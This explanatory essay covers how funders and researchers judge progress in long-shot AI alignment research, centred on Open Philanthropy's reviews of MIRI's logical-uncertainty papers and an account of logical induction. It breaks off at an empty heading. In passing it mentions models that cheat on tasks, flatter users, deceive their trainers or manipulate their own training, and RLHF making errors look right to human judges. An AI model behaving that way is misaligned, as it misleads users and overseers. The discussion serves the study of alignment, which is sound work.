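# Intermediate milestones and progress signals in long-shot AI alignment research

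## What counts as progress when the goal is years away

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of it concerns systems already in use. For example, researchers train a chatbot to flatter its users less, then count how often it still does. But a good part of the field concerns systems nobody has built, which would outperform people at most intellectual work and whose errors or hidden aims could do irreversible harm. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that there is little scientific consensus on how hard such systems will be to align. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has written that the difficulty could lie "anywhere on the spectrum from very easy to impossible".

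Some researchers work directly on this harder problem. They are looking for a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, or for a way to read a neural network's computations well enough to catch it lying. These are long-shot programs, meaning each has a small chance of producing a very valuable result years from now.

Funding such work can still make sense. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest early funder of alignment research, explained why in a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving". A $1 million grant that will certainly prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected benefit as a grant of the same size with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing, so a funder who cares about expected benefit should like them equally. Open Philanthropy therefore said it was willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It also chose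 not to require strong evidence before making a grant, because doing so would steer it toward ideas that others had already explored and funded. Instead, it relied on people who knew a field deeply and were excited about a project.

That is a reason to start a project, but it is much less help in deciding whether to continue in the fourth year of a grant. If nine in ten bets are supposed to fail, a good bet and a bad one would both probably have little to show after four years.

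Engineers can usually measure progress by testing whether the thing they are building works. People who make AI more capable do this all the time. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why alignment researchers cannot work this way. Nobody can safely put a very advanced AI in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead study proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what they care about, such as a model's score on an honesty test or its behavior when someone has deliberately trained a flaw into it. They then have to judge how much they can infer from the proxy about the real case.

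Other sciences have recovered from mistaken judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think alignment researchers cannot count on correcting their mistakes this way, because the observation that reveals a mistake might be a misaligned system already out in the world. This contrast can be overstated. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* accepts that nobody can safely test a technique on a superintelligence, but still argues that safety research is not so drastically different from other research. Either way, people who fund or run alignment programs have to judge them on evidence that falls short of the final test.

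### Milestones, signals and two different questions

A milestone is an intermediate result that someone names in advance so that observers can judge the program by whether it achieves that result. For example, a team might announce in January that it will prove a certain theorem by December. A progress signal is anything an observer takes as evidence that the program is advancing, whether or not anyone named it beforehand. If an outside mathematician unexpectedly adopts the team's methods, that is a progress signal but not a milestone.

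Signals also differ in who can read them. A legible signal is one that a person can check without sharing the researchers' background or intuitions. A mathematician who thinks the whole program misguided can still check its proofs, whereas the team's own feeling that an old confusion has lifted is hardly legible at all. Legible work is also easier to find. Arb Research, a research consultancy, goes through the whole field every year, and in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* the reviewers admit that they try to include early, illegible work, mostly fail, and end up with things one can already write a paper about. (Whether visible milestones also change what researchers choose to work on is a separate worry.)

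Asking whether a research program is making progress can mean asking whether it is advancing toward its stated goal (the progress question) or whether reaching that goal would make advanced AI safer (the relevance question).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can count as progress and still, on one view, fail on relevance. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. If the goal is a model that follows instructions and gives answers people like, RLHF has succeeded, and AI companies routinely use it. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, training on human approval makes output look right to human judges, and on tasks where human judgment makes systematic errors, the model's remaining errors will resemble the ones people miss. A method that works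 well because people can tell good answers from bad may therefore hide failures once they no longer can.

Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that solving the safety problems company leaders can easily see may do net harm, because it leads them to deploy advanced AI sooner, with the obscure problems still unsolved. One commenter on the essay went further and gave RLHF as the main example of progress that makes the obscure problems worse. But Dai also reports a counterargument from Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, that aligning today's models may be a prerequisite for aligning later ones, so the work builds knowledge that researchers will need.

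Arb Research lists many assumptions needed for adjusting a model by optimizing its output to be enough for advanced AI. For example, progress must be fairly smooth, models must find it hard to deceive people on the first try, and training must not give models hidden goals of their own. A critic and a defender of RLHF could agree on every measured score and still disagree about these assumptions.

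### Numbers, experiments and arguments

How clearly a program can show progress depends a good deal on the kind of research it does. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. The essay is about which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI, but the scheme is also useful for judging human programs.

Carlsmith uses "number-go-up" research to mean work judged mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Much AI capabilities research is like this, and so is some alignment research, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks or tells users what they want to hear. AI agents can now do some of this work. In the experiments of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), each attempt took about half an hour of training on one graphics processor,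 so an agent could try hundreds of ideas. One agent, Claude Sonnet 5, trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 until its alignment score on Petri, an automated audit, nearly matched the finished model's. Agents can't work this way on problems that have no benchmark.

Carlsmith's next group is "normal science", in which people ask whether an experiment was good, what the hypothesis predicts and whether it fits the data. Mathematics belongs here too, because people have strong, settled ways to check a proof. Carlsmith puts much of current alignment research in this group, including the finding that a language model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways.

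That leaves conceptual research, where neither experiment nor proof can settle a question in time, so people have to think and argue about it. Philosophy is the standard example. Philosophers have a poor record of reaching agreement, though Carlsmith notes that they often agree fairly well on which work is good even when they disagree about the answers. A funder might therefore find that expert reviewers vouch for the quality of a program's papers but have no settled view on whether the program is right.

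Whether research counts as conceptual depends on how it can be checked, not on how deep its ideas are. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because astronomers could test its predictions. Work can stop being conceptual once it becomes testable. When researchers first discussed AI systems that deceive their trainers, they had no system on which to test their ideas, and now they do. A single paper can also be only partly conceptual. Carlsmith lists a 2016 attempt to formalize reasoning under logical uncertainty as conceptual, although it is full of proofs. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but people have to argue about whether the formalism captures anything that matters for AI.

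One critic of the essay thought the three groups were a distraction, because all that matters is how easily people can check progress, and that is a matter of degree. In the critic's view, a few people in biology with good judgment often work out the truth early from indirect evidence, then collect more and more direct evidence until the doubters have to give in. The critic thought philosophy lacks that last stage, so its bad ideas survive. If this is right, a long-shot program might be on the right track for years while only a handful of people can tell, and outsiders have no good way to identify those people.

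The critic seems right that ease of checking is what counts in the end. Carlsmith's answer to what makes a result easy to check is that it can be tested by experiment or formally proved, which gives funders something to look for. Even experiments need care. Another critic described two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Both were repeatable, but one rested on a mistaken assumption about what it measured, so running them again would never have resolved the conflict. A test of honesty in a language model can have the same problem.

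### How much a milestone can tell

Suppose a funder estimates that a program has a 5% chance of success. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how much reaching a milestone should change that estimate. To use it, the funder also needs to estimate how likely the program is to reach the milestone if it will eventually succeed, and how likely if it will eventually fail.

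It is easiest to picture 2,000 such programs, of which 100 will succeed and 1,900 will fail. Set them an easy milestone, one that 90% of the eventual successes hit and 60% of the eventual failures hit too. Then 90 successes and 1,140 failures get through, and the chance that a program which hit the milestone will succeed is

90 / (90 + 1,140) ≈ 7.3%.

Of the 770 programs that missed the milestone, 10 succeeded, or about 1.3%. In another example, the milestone is demanding, and half of the successes but only 5% of the failures hit it.

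| Milestone | Hit if the program will succeed | Hit if it will fail | Programs that hit, of 2,000 | Chance of success after a hit | Chance of success after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 60% | 1,230 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| Demanding | 50% | 5% | 145 | 34% | 2.7% |

Hitting the easy milestone barely changes the chance of success, since most programs that eventually fail hit it too. Missing it cuts that chance to about a quarter of what it was. Easy milestones are therefore informative mainly when missed, which is a problem because programs naturally report the ones they hit. Hitting the demanding milestone is more informative than missing it, because a hit multiplies the chance of success by nearly seven, while a miss cuts it roughly in half.

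However, a funder who drops every program that misses a demanding milestone will drop 50 of the 100 that would have succeeded. With the easy milestone, the funder would drop only 10 of those and still drop 760 programs that would have failed.

Meeting several milestones in a row may be weaker evidence than it looks. Three easy milestones would raise the estimated chance of success from 5% to about 15% if they were independent. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that results from one line of research tend to share assumptions and methods. If all three milestones rest on the same assumption, the second and third add little to the first, and the funder's estimate should still be near 7%.

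The 90% and the 60% are themselves judgments, and people often disagree about them. Someone who thinks a program's theorems have no bearing on its goal will say that a doomed program would prove them just as often as a promising one, so for that person the theorems are no evidence. "Success" also needs a definition. If it means reaching the program's own goal, then the 34% is only the chance of reaching that goal, not the chance that doing so would help with advanced AI. A funder who thinks there is a 10% chance that the goal would help is left with 3.4%, and no milestone of this sort will bring that above 10%.

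### Results that do not have to wait for better AI

Some milestones are out of reach for now because they need AI systems that do not exist yet. In 2018 researchers proposed having two AI systems debate each other so that a human judge could work out which was right, but nobody could test the idea properly until models could argue. Even a sound program in that position has little to show in its early years.

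A capability-independent subresult is a partial result that researchers can reach and check without waiting for more capable AI, and that keeps its value as AI improves. The clearest case is a theorem about all reasoners with limited computing time. Mathematicians can check it today, and it will still be true of AI systems in 2040, though it may not be relevant to them.

Capability-independence, meaning that a result still holds as AI systems become more capable, is different from not speeding up AI capabilities. Many safety researchers also care about the latter because they do not want to hasten the arrival of dangerous systems. A filter that blocks the particular prompts people use to trick one current chatbot does not make AI more capable, but it may be worthless as soon as the next model comes out. A theorem about how to train networks with less data could hold for every future system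 and also help companies build those systems sooner.

Experiments on present models often fail the second half of the definition, which requires them to keep their value. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a set of papers that all assume a model cannot manipulate its own training. The papers may be correct when they come out, but if a later model learns to do so, they all stop being evidence at the same time. A funder who had counted each paper as a separate sign of progress would then have to stop counting all of them.

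## Open Philanthropy's 2016 expert review of MIRI's papers

To decide how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2016, Open Philanthropy had to judge a research program whose results were mostly mathematical. MIRI is a nonprofit that does mathematics and computer science research to reduce the risks of advanced AI. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of machines smarter than people. In 2013 it took its current name and turned to technical research. The following year it set out an agenda for agent foundations, mathematical research on what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals.

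Everything the reviewers read dealt with one of two problems from that agenda. The first is logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to claims that logic already settles but nobody has time to work out. For example, the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is fixed, so ordinary probability theory requires the claim that it is 7 to have a probability of either 0 or 1, but a sensible person who hasn't computed it would say about 1 in 10. The second is reflective reasoning, or how a system can reason reliably about programs that resemble itself. A program might need to do this to decide whether a new version of itself is safe to install. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make this difficult because they show that a powerful, consistent logical system can't prove its own consistency.

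Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate. MIRI was not part of academia, its work often fell between academic subfields, and few people clearly had the background to judge it. Open Philanthropy therefore decided to have experts read individual papers in detail.

### How the review worked

MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. One was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who had built a form of reflective reasoning into HOL, a logic for checking proofs by computer. The other four were about logical uncertainty: a paper on a property called inductive coherence, a paper on predicting computations whose answers arrive late, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors", and a new result on logical induction that MIRI had not written up and was keeping confidential.

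MIRI helped choose the papers, but Open Philanthropy asked for a selection that favored newer staff because it wanted to know what MIRI's next hire might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano might have been involved in, since he was by then an Open Philanthropy advisor.

Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all researchers in machine learning or AI safety, served as technical advisors, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Three of the papers got two outside reviews each, and the HOL paper got one because very few people had the right background. Open Philanthropy did not explain why eight reviewers produced seven reviews. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk,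 heard the logical induction result, and both wrote reviews of it.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, mainly to work out whether it would make advanced AI safer. At the end he met for a day with the advisors, with Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, and with Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2016), reprinted the email in which Beckstead explained what he would ask. He would ask the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were, how hard they were to get and how much they improved understanding of reasoning by a thinker who cannot work out everything. He would ask only the advisors about AI risk. They were to judge how much progress the papers made on MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda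 was any good, and then how much further results like these would help with AI risk.

The advisors assessed progress and relevance separately. One advisor doubted that the problem behind the HOL paper would ever cause trouble for a real AI system, but still called the paper "a meaningful step forward" if the problem was real. A single overall grade could not have distinguished that opinion from a low view of the paper itself.

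### The verdict

Open Philanthropy summarized the work as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was the clear exception. Its outside reviewer estimated, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), that only about 20 people in the world could begin such a project immediately. Kosoy's draft got very mixed reviews.

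The advisors also estimated that the reviewed results, taken together, were roughly what one would expect from an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over one to three years. They thought a student with a supervisor would have done substantially more. The estimate didn't cover everything MIRI had produced, but it was still a discouraging comparison for an organization that spent $1.65 million in 2015.

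The advisors generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk. Some thought a solution could help but would be hard to reach. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if people built transformative AI within 20 years using deep learning. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning, so events have moved closer to that scenario. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about the research's relevance particularly tentative, and some advisors thought versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value if pursued well.

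Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It said it could have justified any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the one that best signaled its attitude. Much of the case for giving anything had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, it was likely to increase the number and variety of people working on AI risk, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also took into account the chance that its assessment was wrong.

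The grant was the largest MIRI had received (MIRI, 2016), but other donors may have taken a different signal from it. With four days left in that autumn's fundraiser, MIRI had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35% to 60% of what he had expected from past fundraisers. He wondered whether donors now thought Open Philanthropy would pay for everything. One critic of MIRI suspected that donors had become less enthusiastic after reading the write-up. Either way, a funder that publishes its assessment can change how much money a program gets from other donors.

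### What MIRI had predicted

Before sending the papers out, Beckstead asked Soares to predict what the reviewers would think, to help Open Philanthropy interpret the results. Soares gave probabilities that reviewers would find each paper bad, "meh" or good, and warned that he hadn't thought too hard about the numbers. His forecasts for the outside reviewers can be compared with their reviews.

| Paper | Forecast: bad / meh / good | What the outside reviewers thought |
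|---|---|---|
| Inductive coherence | 20% / 60% / 20% | One thought the theorems seemed correct but not particularly interesting; the other was not extremely impressed |
| Late-arriving answers | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found gaps in the proofs; the other thought the paper added very little |
| Reflection in HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | The one reviewer called it an important milestone |
| Optimal predictors | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

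Soares's prediction for the reviews of "Inductive Coherence" was about right. He had given the HOL paper a 10% chance of a good review, and it got a very good one. He thought the paper on late-arriving answers would most likely get "meh" reviews, but they were closer to "bad".

He expected the advisors to rate the papers higher for progress on MIRI's own terms than for importance to AI risk. For progress, he gave a 45% chance of "good" for inductive coherence and 50% for the HOL paper. For importance, he gave 20% and 15%, and thought "bad" was the most likely rating for both papers. MIRI was therefore not surprised that the advisors doubted the relevance of the work.

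MIRI had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, because the reviewers had no time for the long conversations they would need. If that is true, poor reviews are no evidence against the program. But MIRI could have made the same prediction if it were making no progress. Soares believed in the work, so his percentages are roughly right for a good program. A funder would also need the percentages for a program making no progress, which Beckstead did not ask for. If such a program had, say, a 2% chance of a good review for the HOL paper, against Soares's 10%, the good review it got was strong evidence in MIRI's favor.

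### A gap in a proof

Soares made a firmer prediction about errors, writing that he would be "quite surprised" if the reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer did find such a flaw, in the paper on late-arriving answers.

That paper is about a forecaster who predicts the results of long computations and may have to wait any length of time to learn each answer. Its main theorem is that if one forecaster in a pool makes the best predictions possible given what is known at the time, the paper's algorithm eventually learns to predict as well as that forecaster. The proof compares forecasters on a chosen series of test predictions. The reviewer pointed out that the length of the series is random, so seeing one test result might provide information about later outcomes. A quantity that the proof takes to be zero on average might then have a nonzero average. The proof also applied an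 inequality that holds only for fixed numbers to a random one, and it assumed without justification that the test results form a Markov chain, a sequence in which the past affects the next step only through the present one.

The reviewer concluded that nobody could rely on the results as they stood, but suspected that the proof was fixable with considerable effort. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published a note confirming that the test results depend only on earlier observations and do form a Markov chain, and MIRI added the clarifications to the paper. The reviewer had already suggested a fix for the misused inequality.

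One reviewer found a flaw that the authors had missed, and they answered it within months. Open Philanthropy published three reviews of the paper, and the other two did not mention this problem. The second outside reviewer complained of hand-waving and wanted tighter proofs, while the advisor called the technical quality reasonable.

The reviewers also disagreed about how hard the work was, which should be one of the easier things for an expert to judge. The one who found the gap thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right knowledge could replicate the results in a couple of weeks and would need a month or two to write up a correct argument. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two". Soares later wrote that the proof had taken less than a week, but he thought its difficulty was the wrong thing to measure.

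### MIRI's objections to the choice of papers

Soares considered the papers on inductive coherence and on late-arriving answers to be one result, and he had listed them that way. Each gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. The first method respects logical relations, so claims that exclude each other never get probabilities adding up to more than 1. The second learns from patterns, so after seeing enough digits of pi it treats a distant digit as equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. He agreed that neither paper was compelling alone. MIRI was interested because the simple ways of getting these two abilities did not work together, and the attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. An outside reviewer who received only one of the papers was unlikely to see this.

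Soares thought the impressive step was noticing that these were separate abilities and that the obvious methods for them conflicted. The reviewers were mostly judging how hard it was to get from that idea to a proof. He considered this reasonable, since in hindsight it is much easier to judge how hard a proof was than how hard an idea was. The advisor who reviewed the inductive coherence paper made a similar point, writing that the paper's value would have to rest on conceptual insight, that insight is hard to assess, and that the tension between the two methods might turn out to be more interesting than the paper.

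Soares had also proposed a different paper as his fifth result, a solution to a game theory problem about agents who reason about each other. He gave it at least a 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any paper that Open Philanthropy used, but Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet the other criteria. Soares described the episode as an honest miscommunication. He had meant to warn Open Philanthropy that the papers it used were weak evidence about MIRI's technical output. He thought the staff had heard only that the outside reviews would be weak evidence, and so still gave weight to the advisors' opinions of the same papers.

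The critic who had wondered about the fundraiser found this hard to accept. He argued that MIRI should have sent its best papers by academic standards, since its technical quality was in doubt. He could hardly imagine a fairer review, given that Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had put in 100 hours. He thought blaming a lack of understanding made MIRI look more like "a mystical tradition than a research group".

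The selection of papers put MIRI at a disadvantage, partly because of Open Philanthropy's own rules, and a better selection would probably have raised the ratings for technical quality. It would have done little to reduce the doubts about relevance, since one of the two advisors who read the HOL paper rated it less promising than usual as safety research, even though the paper had impressed its readers.

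### What the research was supposed to do

Some of those doubts came from disagreement about how the research was meant to help. One advisor thought MIRI was imagining a powerful AI that proves theorems about the world. Soares replied that practical advanced AI will almost certainly not be based on logic. He expects any such system to face questions it cannot fully work out, and he thinks logic is the simplest setting for studying how to reason about them well. He also thinks people have little chance of making a system's reasoning reliable without a principled understanding of it.

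An outside reviewer objected that the inductive coherence algorithm's running time grows doubly exponentially, which makes it hopeless in practice. Soares regarded even that running time as progress, because earlier theories of ideal reasoning from evidence describe methods that no computer could carry out.

Dewey published his own view in an essay in the summer of 2017. The best case he could reconstruct for MIRI's work was that people may be unable to intervene once an AI system is capable enough, that designers without a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic. On this argument, it is safest to understand reasoning first. Dewey agreed with much of this, including that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would lead to catastrophe. But he thought it unlikely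 that MIRI's approach would produce a theory that applied to the first advanced systems.

Dewey's main evidence was the record of similar theories. AIXI, for example, is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Dewey had found no case in which anyone used a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. He wrote that attempts to do so would be very informative and were the most likely way for him to become more confident in MIRI's work. This is close to a full milestone, because a skeptic named in advance a result that would persuade him, and researchers could try for it with existing AI systems. Soares answered that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with the basic theory of Turing, Shannon and Bayes.

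Dewey estimated that if MIRI's research reached maturity and people did little other alignment research, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other approaches, above all training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A 10% chance can still justify support from a funder that expects most of its grants to fail, and Dewey favored funding some of this work.

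Five years later, Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, were still trying to establish the argument for the research, and found four versions of it. The most modest is that the work helps people understand some topics that matter for safety, with no claim that it does more good than other research. MIRI's staff have often argued for deconfusion, the idea that nobody can align an advanced AI while people remain so confused about minds and agency, and that becoming less confused would help even without an exact theory. A more ambitious hope is for a theory exact enough for people to build at least one advanced AI system they understand. Some people also hope for a theory exact enough to predict how any AI system will behave, including one that a company has trained without knowing how it works.

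The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the aim of the research. A hopelessly slow algorithm is far from enough for someone who hopes to build an AI system from the theory. If the aim is deconfusion, speed hardly matters, and the reviewer should ask whether the paper makes a confusing subject clearer.

The critics' objections also differ. According to Rice and Manheim, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that MIRI's theories will always be too imprecise for anyone to build further layers of theory on them. They interpret Christiano as thinking that good reasoning is messy and has no exact theory. Dewey worried that even an exact theory might require too many resources to apply. Some critics, including Dewey, seemed to be arguing against the claim that the theory would predict arbitrary AI systems, but Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made that claim. They also noted that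 no academic discipline had fully evaluated the research.

### One reviewer and a larger grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned a deeper reassessment after two years. It expected that renewing the grant then would require a stronger and more easily evaluated case for the relevance of the research, impressive results from a newer MIRI agenda on machine learning, or some other new benefit. But in October 2017, before the two years were up, it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, not far short of the $1.5 million it had decided against a year earlier. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the grant as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received.

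The main reason for the grant was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, by then written up as a full paper, from a single machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors and the machine learning field generally considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was as excited. It said that it would not normally make such a grant to a research group on this basis alone, but it also valued MIRI's thoughtfulness and history in the field. It had by now made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

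The balance of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy skeptical, but it had become more confident in a weaker claim, that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". This is consistent with hits-based giving. The favorable review was a progress signal, but not one Open Philanthropy had said it would need, because the review mostly concerned technical quality and the 2016 conditions concerned relevance.

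One enthusiastic expert among many is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that an agenda is mediocre, and that any given expert has a 1 in 10 chance of loving it anyway. If a funder shows it to 13 experts, as many as the 12 reviewers of 2016 plus the new one, the chance that at least one will love it is

1 − 0.9¹³ ≈ 75%.

The real case was better for MIRI than the calculation suggests. The new reviewer had read a stronger result than most of the 2016 reviewers had seen, and few people meet Open Philanthropy's description of this person. But the calculation shows why a funder in this position should report how many people it asked along with the favorable review.

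Others took the grant as a judgment of the research. In 2016 the critic of MIRI's choice of papers had bet Carl Shulman, who was also following the debate, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would not be more favorable. He paid the money to MIRI, as Shulman chose, and wrote that MIRI must be doing better than he had thought. Open Philanthropy's own view of the research changed less than the size of the grant suggests. When a committee added $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

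### When those closest to the work like it most

Christiano had thought about these topics longer than any other advisor, and he was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought he might understand the alignment problem better than it did, so it counted his optimism as a reason to doubt its own low assessment. MIRI's researchers had spent even longer on the agenda and were even more optimistic. Among the less enthusiastic advisors, one who was unexcited by the HOL paper admitted to being "not well qualified" to judge its technical quality, and the one who saw little value in the inductive coherence paper thought it very possible that they had misunderstood it.

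People may see the value of the work once they understand it, but those who find an agenda promising are also the ones who choose to spend years on it. Even a worthless agenda would therefore have enthusiastic insiders and lukewarm outsiders. Christiano's opinion doesn't clearly separate these explanations either, because he had worked with MIRI.

Dewey is the best evidence against the idea that understanding brings agreement. He had a background in alignment research, had worked with MIRI and spent 100 hours on the question, yet he ended up at about 10%. Soares admitted that the size of this gap surprised him and blamed himself for much of it. He had assumed he was getting his ideas across until a draft of Dewey's showed him how many he had failed to convey. Still, MIRI's staff had spent years on the question, far more than Dewey's 100 hours.

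Dewey considered whether the researchers who were unmoved by MIRI's work had failed to understand it. He thought this was mostly not the case, because the reviewers had described the papers' questions and purposes accurately, and in a few cases had praised them. He also considered a harder example, MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of what it is rational to choose. Few professional philosophers supported that work, but Dewey believed it was a significant step forward, based on the views of a very small number of philosophers who he knew had seriously evaluated it. For MIRI's work on ideal reasoning, the outsiders who had examined it most closely were Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, and most of them were unconvinced.

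Still, because he respected MIRI's researchers, he thought it would be wrong to give them only a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than he was. He wanted funders to support enough of this research to keep producing evidence about whether it applies to advanced AI, and to give other researchers a chance to discover it and take it up. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that.

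## Logical induction and other theorems as evidence of progress

The paper that won over Open Philanthropy's reviewer in 2017 consists mostly of theorems. Theorems are unusually easy to recognize as signs of progress, but a correct proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from certain definitions and assumptions. Whether it is also evidence of progress, or of safer AI, depends on those definitions and assumptions.

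*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses logical uncertainty. It gives the example of someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of pi and is uncertain whether it is a 7.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this kind of doubt, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is in fact a 7. In logic a true mathematical claim follows from anything, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But mathematicians often become fairly confident of an unproved conjecture because there is a lot of evidence for it. The problem is to explain why such confidence is reasonable.

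### Probabilities as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in an imaginary market that sells shares in every mathematical claim. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents on day n means the reasoner gives the claim a 50% probability on that day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes what it has proved so far. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner's job is to set good prices long before the prover gets to the claims.

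To define "good", the researchers imagine traders who try to beat the market. A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at that day's prices. It has to be fairly fast, in the sense that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n⁵. (Computer scientists call this polynomial time.)

A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. The outcomes that count as possible on a given day depend on what the prover has published by that day. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the prover takes ten days to publish the theorem, the trader could lose at most $5. After that it gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

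Traders can profit without knowing which claims are true. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one claim at 20 cents and ten in another at 30 cents, and the prover then publishes that at least one of the two claims holds. The trader has paid $5 for shares worth at least $10, even if nobody ever proves either claim.

A logical inductor is a market that no fast trader can exploit. The main theorem is that for any theorem prover, some program computes the prices of a logical inductor. The program works through a list of all the fast traders, adding more each day. It gives each trader a limited budget and combines them into one trading firm, with weights that shrink quickly enough to keep the firm's total risk finite. Then it searches for prices at which the firm can make almost nothing. If any trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, and the prices prevent that.

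Such prices always exist because the traders' strategies have to change smoothly with the price. Without this rule, a claim such as "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no such price. Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents, since the claim would then be true, and sell at 50 cents or more. If they have to move gradually from buying to selling, there is some price in between at which they do neither.

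### What follows, and when

Many useful properties follow from nobody being able to exploit the market. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does. For a given input n, the only way to prove the claim may be to run the program, which could take longer than the age of the universe. The price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" still gets close to $1 by day n, because otherwise a trader who had noticed the pattern could keep buying cheap shares and wait for them to pay out.

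If no fast method can predict distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents until someone computes the digit. If the price stayed near 15 cents instead, a trader could sell one share, wait for the answer and then sell another. The trader would have to pay out $1 about one time in ten, so it would make about 5 cents a share on average.

The paper also lists 17 properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, some dating back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950 or the philosopher Ian Hacking in 1967. The researchers designed their algorithm to have just two, namely that a computer can run it and that traders can't exploit it in practice. Ten more followed as theorems. This seems to me the best evidence that the work was progress on its own terms, because most of the targets came from people who had nothing to do with MIRI. Garrabrant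 and colleagues chose which properties to list, but they included some that their algorithm doesn't have, one of which is provably incompatible with some of the others.

The guarantees hold only in the long run. If the prices on the first billion days were replaced with nonsense, the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader needs unlimited winnings to exploit the market and a billion days can provide only finite ones. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. A program that could calculate, for every provable claim, the day after which its price stays above 99 cents could be used to decide which claims are provable, which is impossible. *On Learning to Prove* (2019), an outside paper on a similar problem, makes the same point about finite times.

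The algorithm is also extremely slow, and it cannot focus on a question that somebody needs answered. MIRI called it "computable (though inefficient)" in its announcement, *New paper* (2016), and the paper describes its "abysmal runtime".

### Between a theorem and a safer AI

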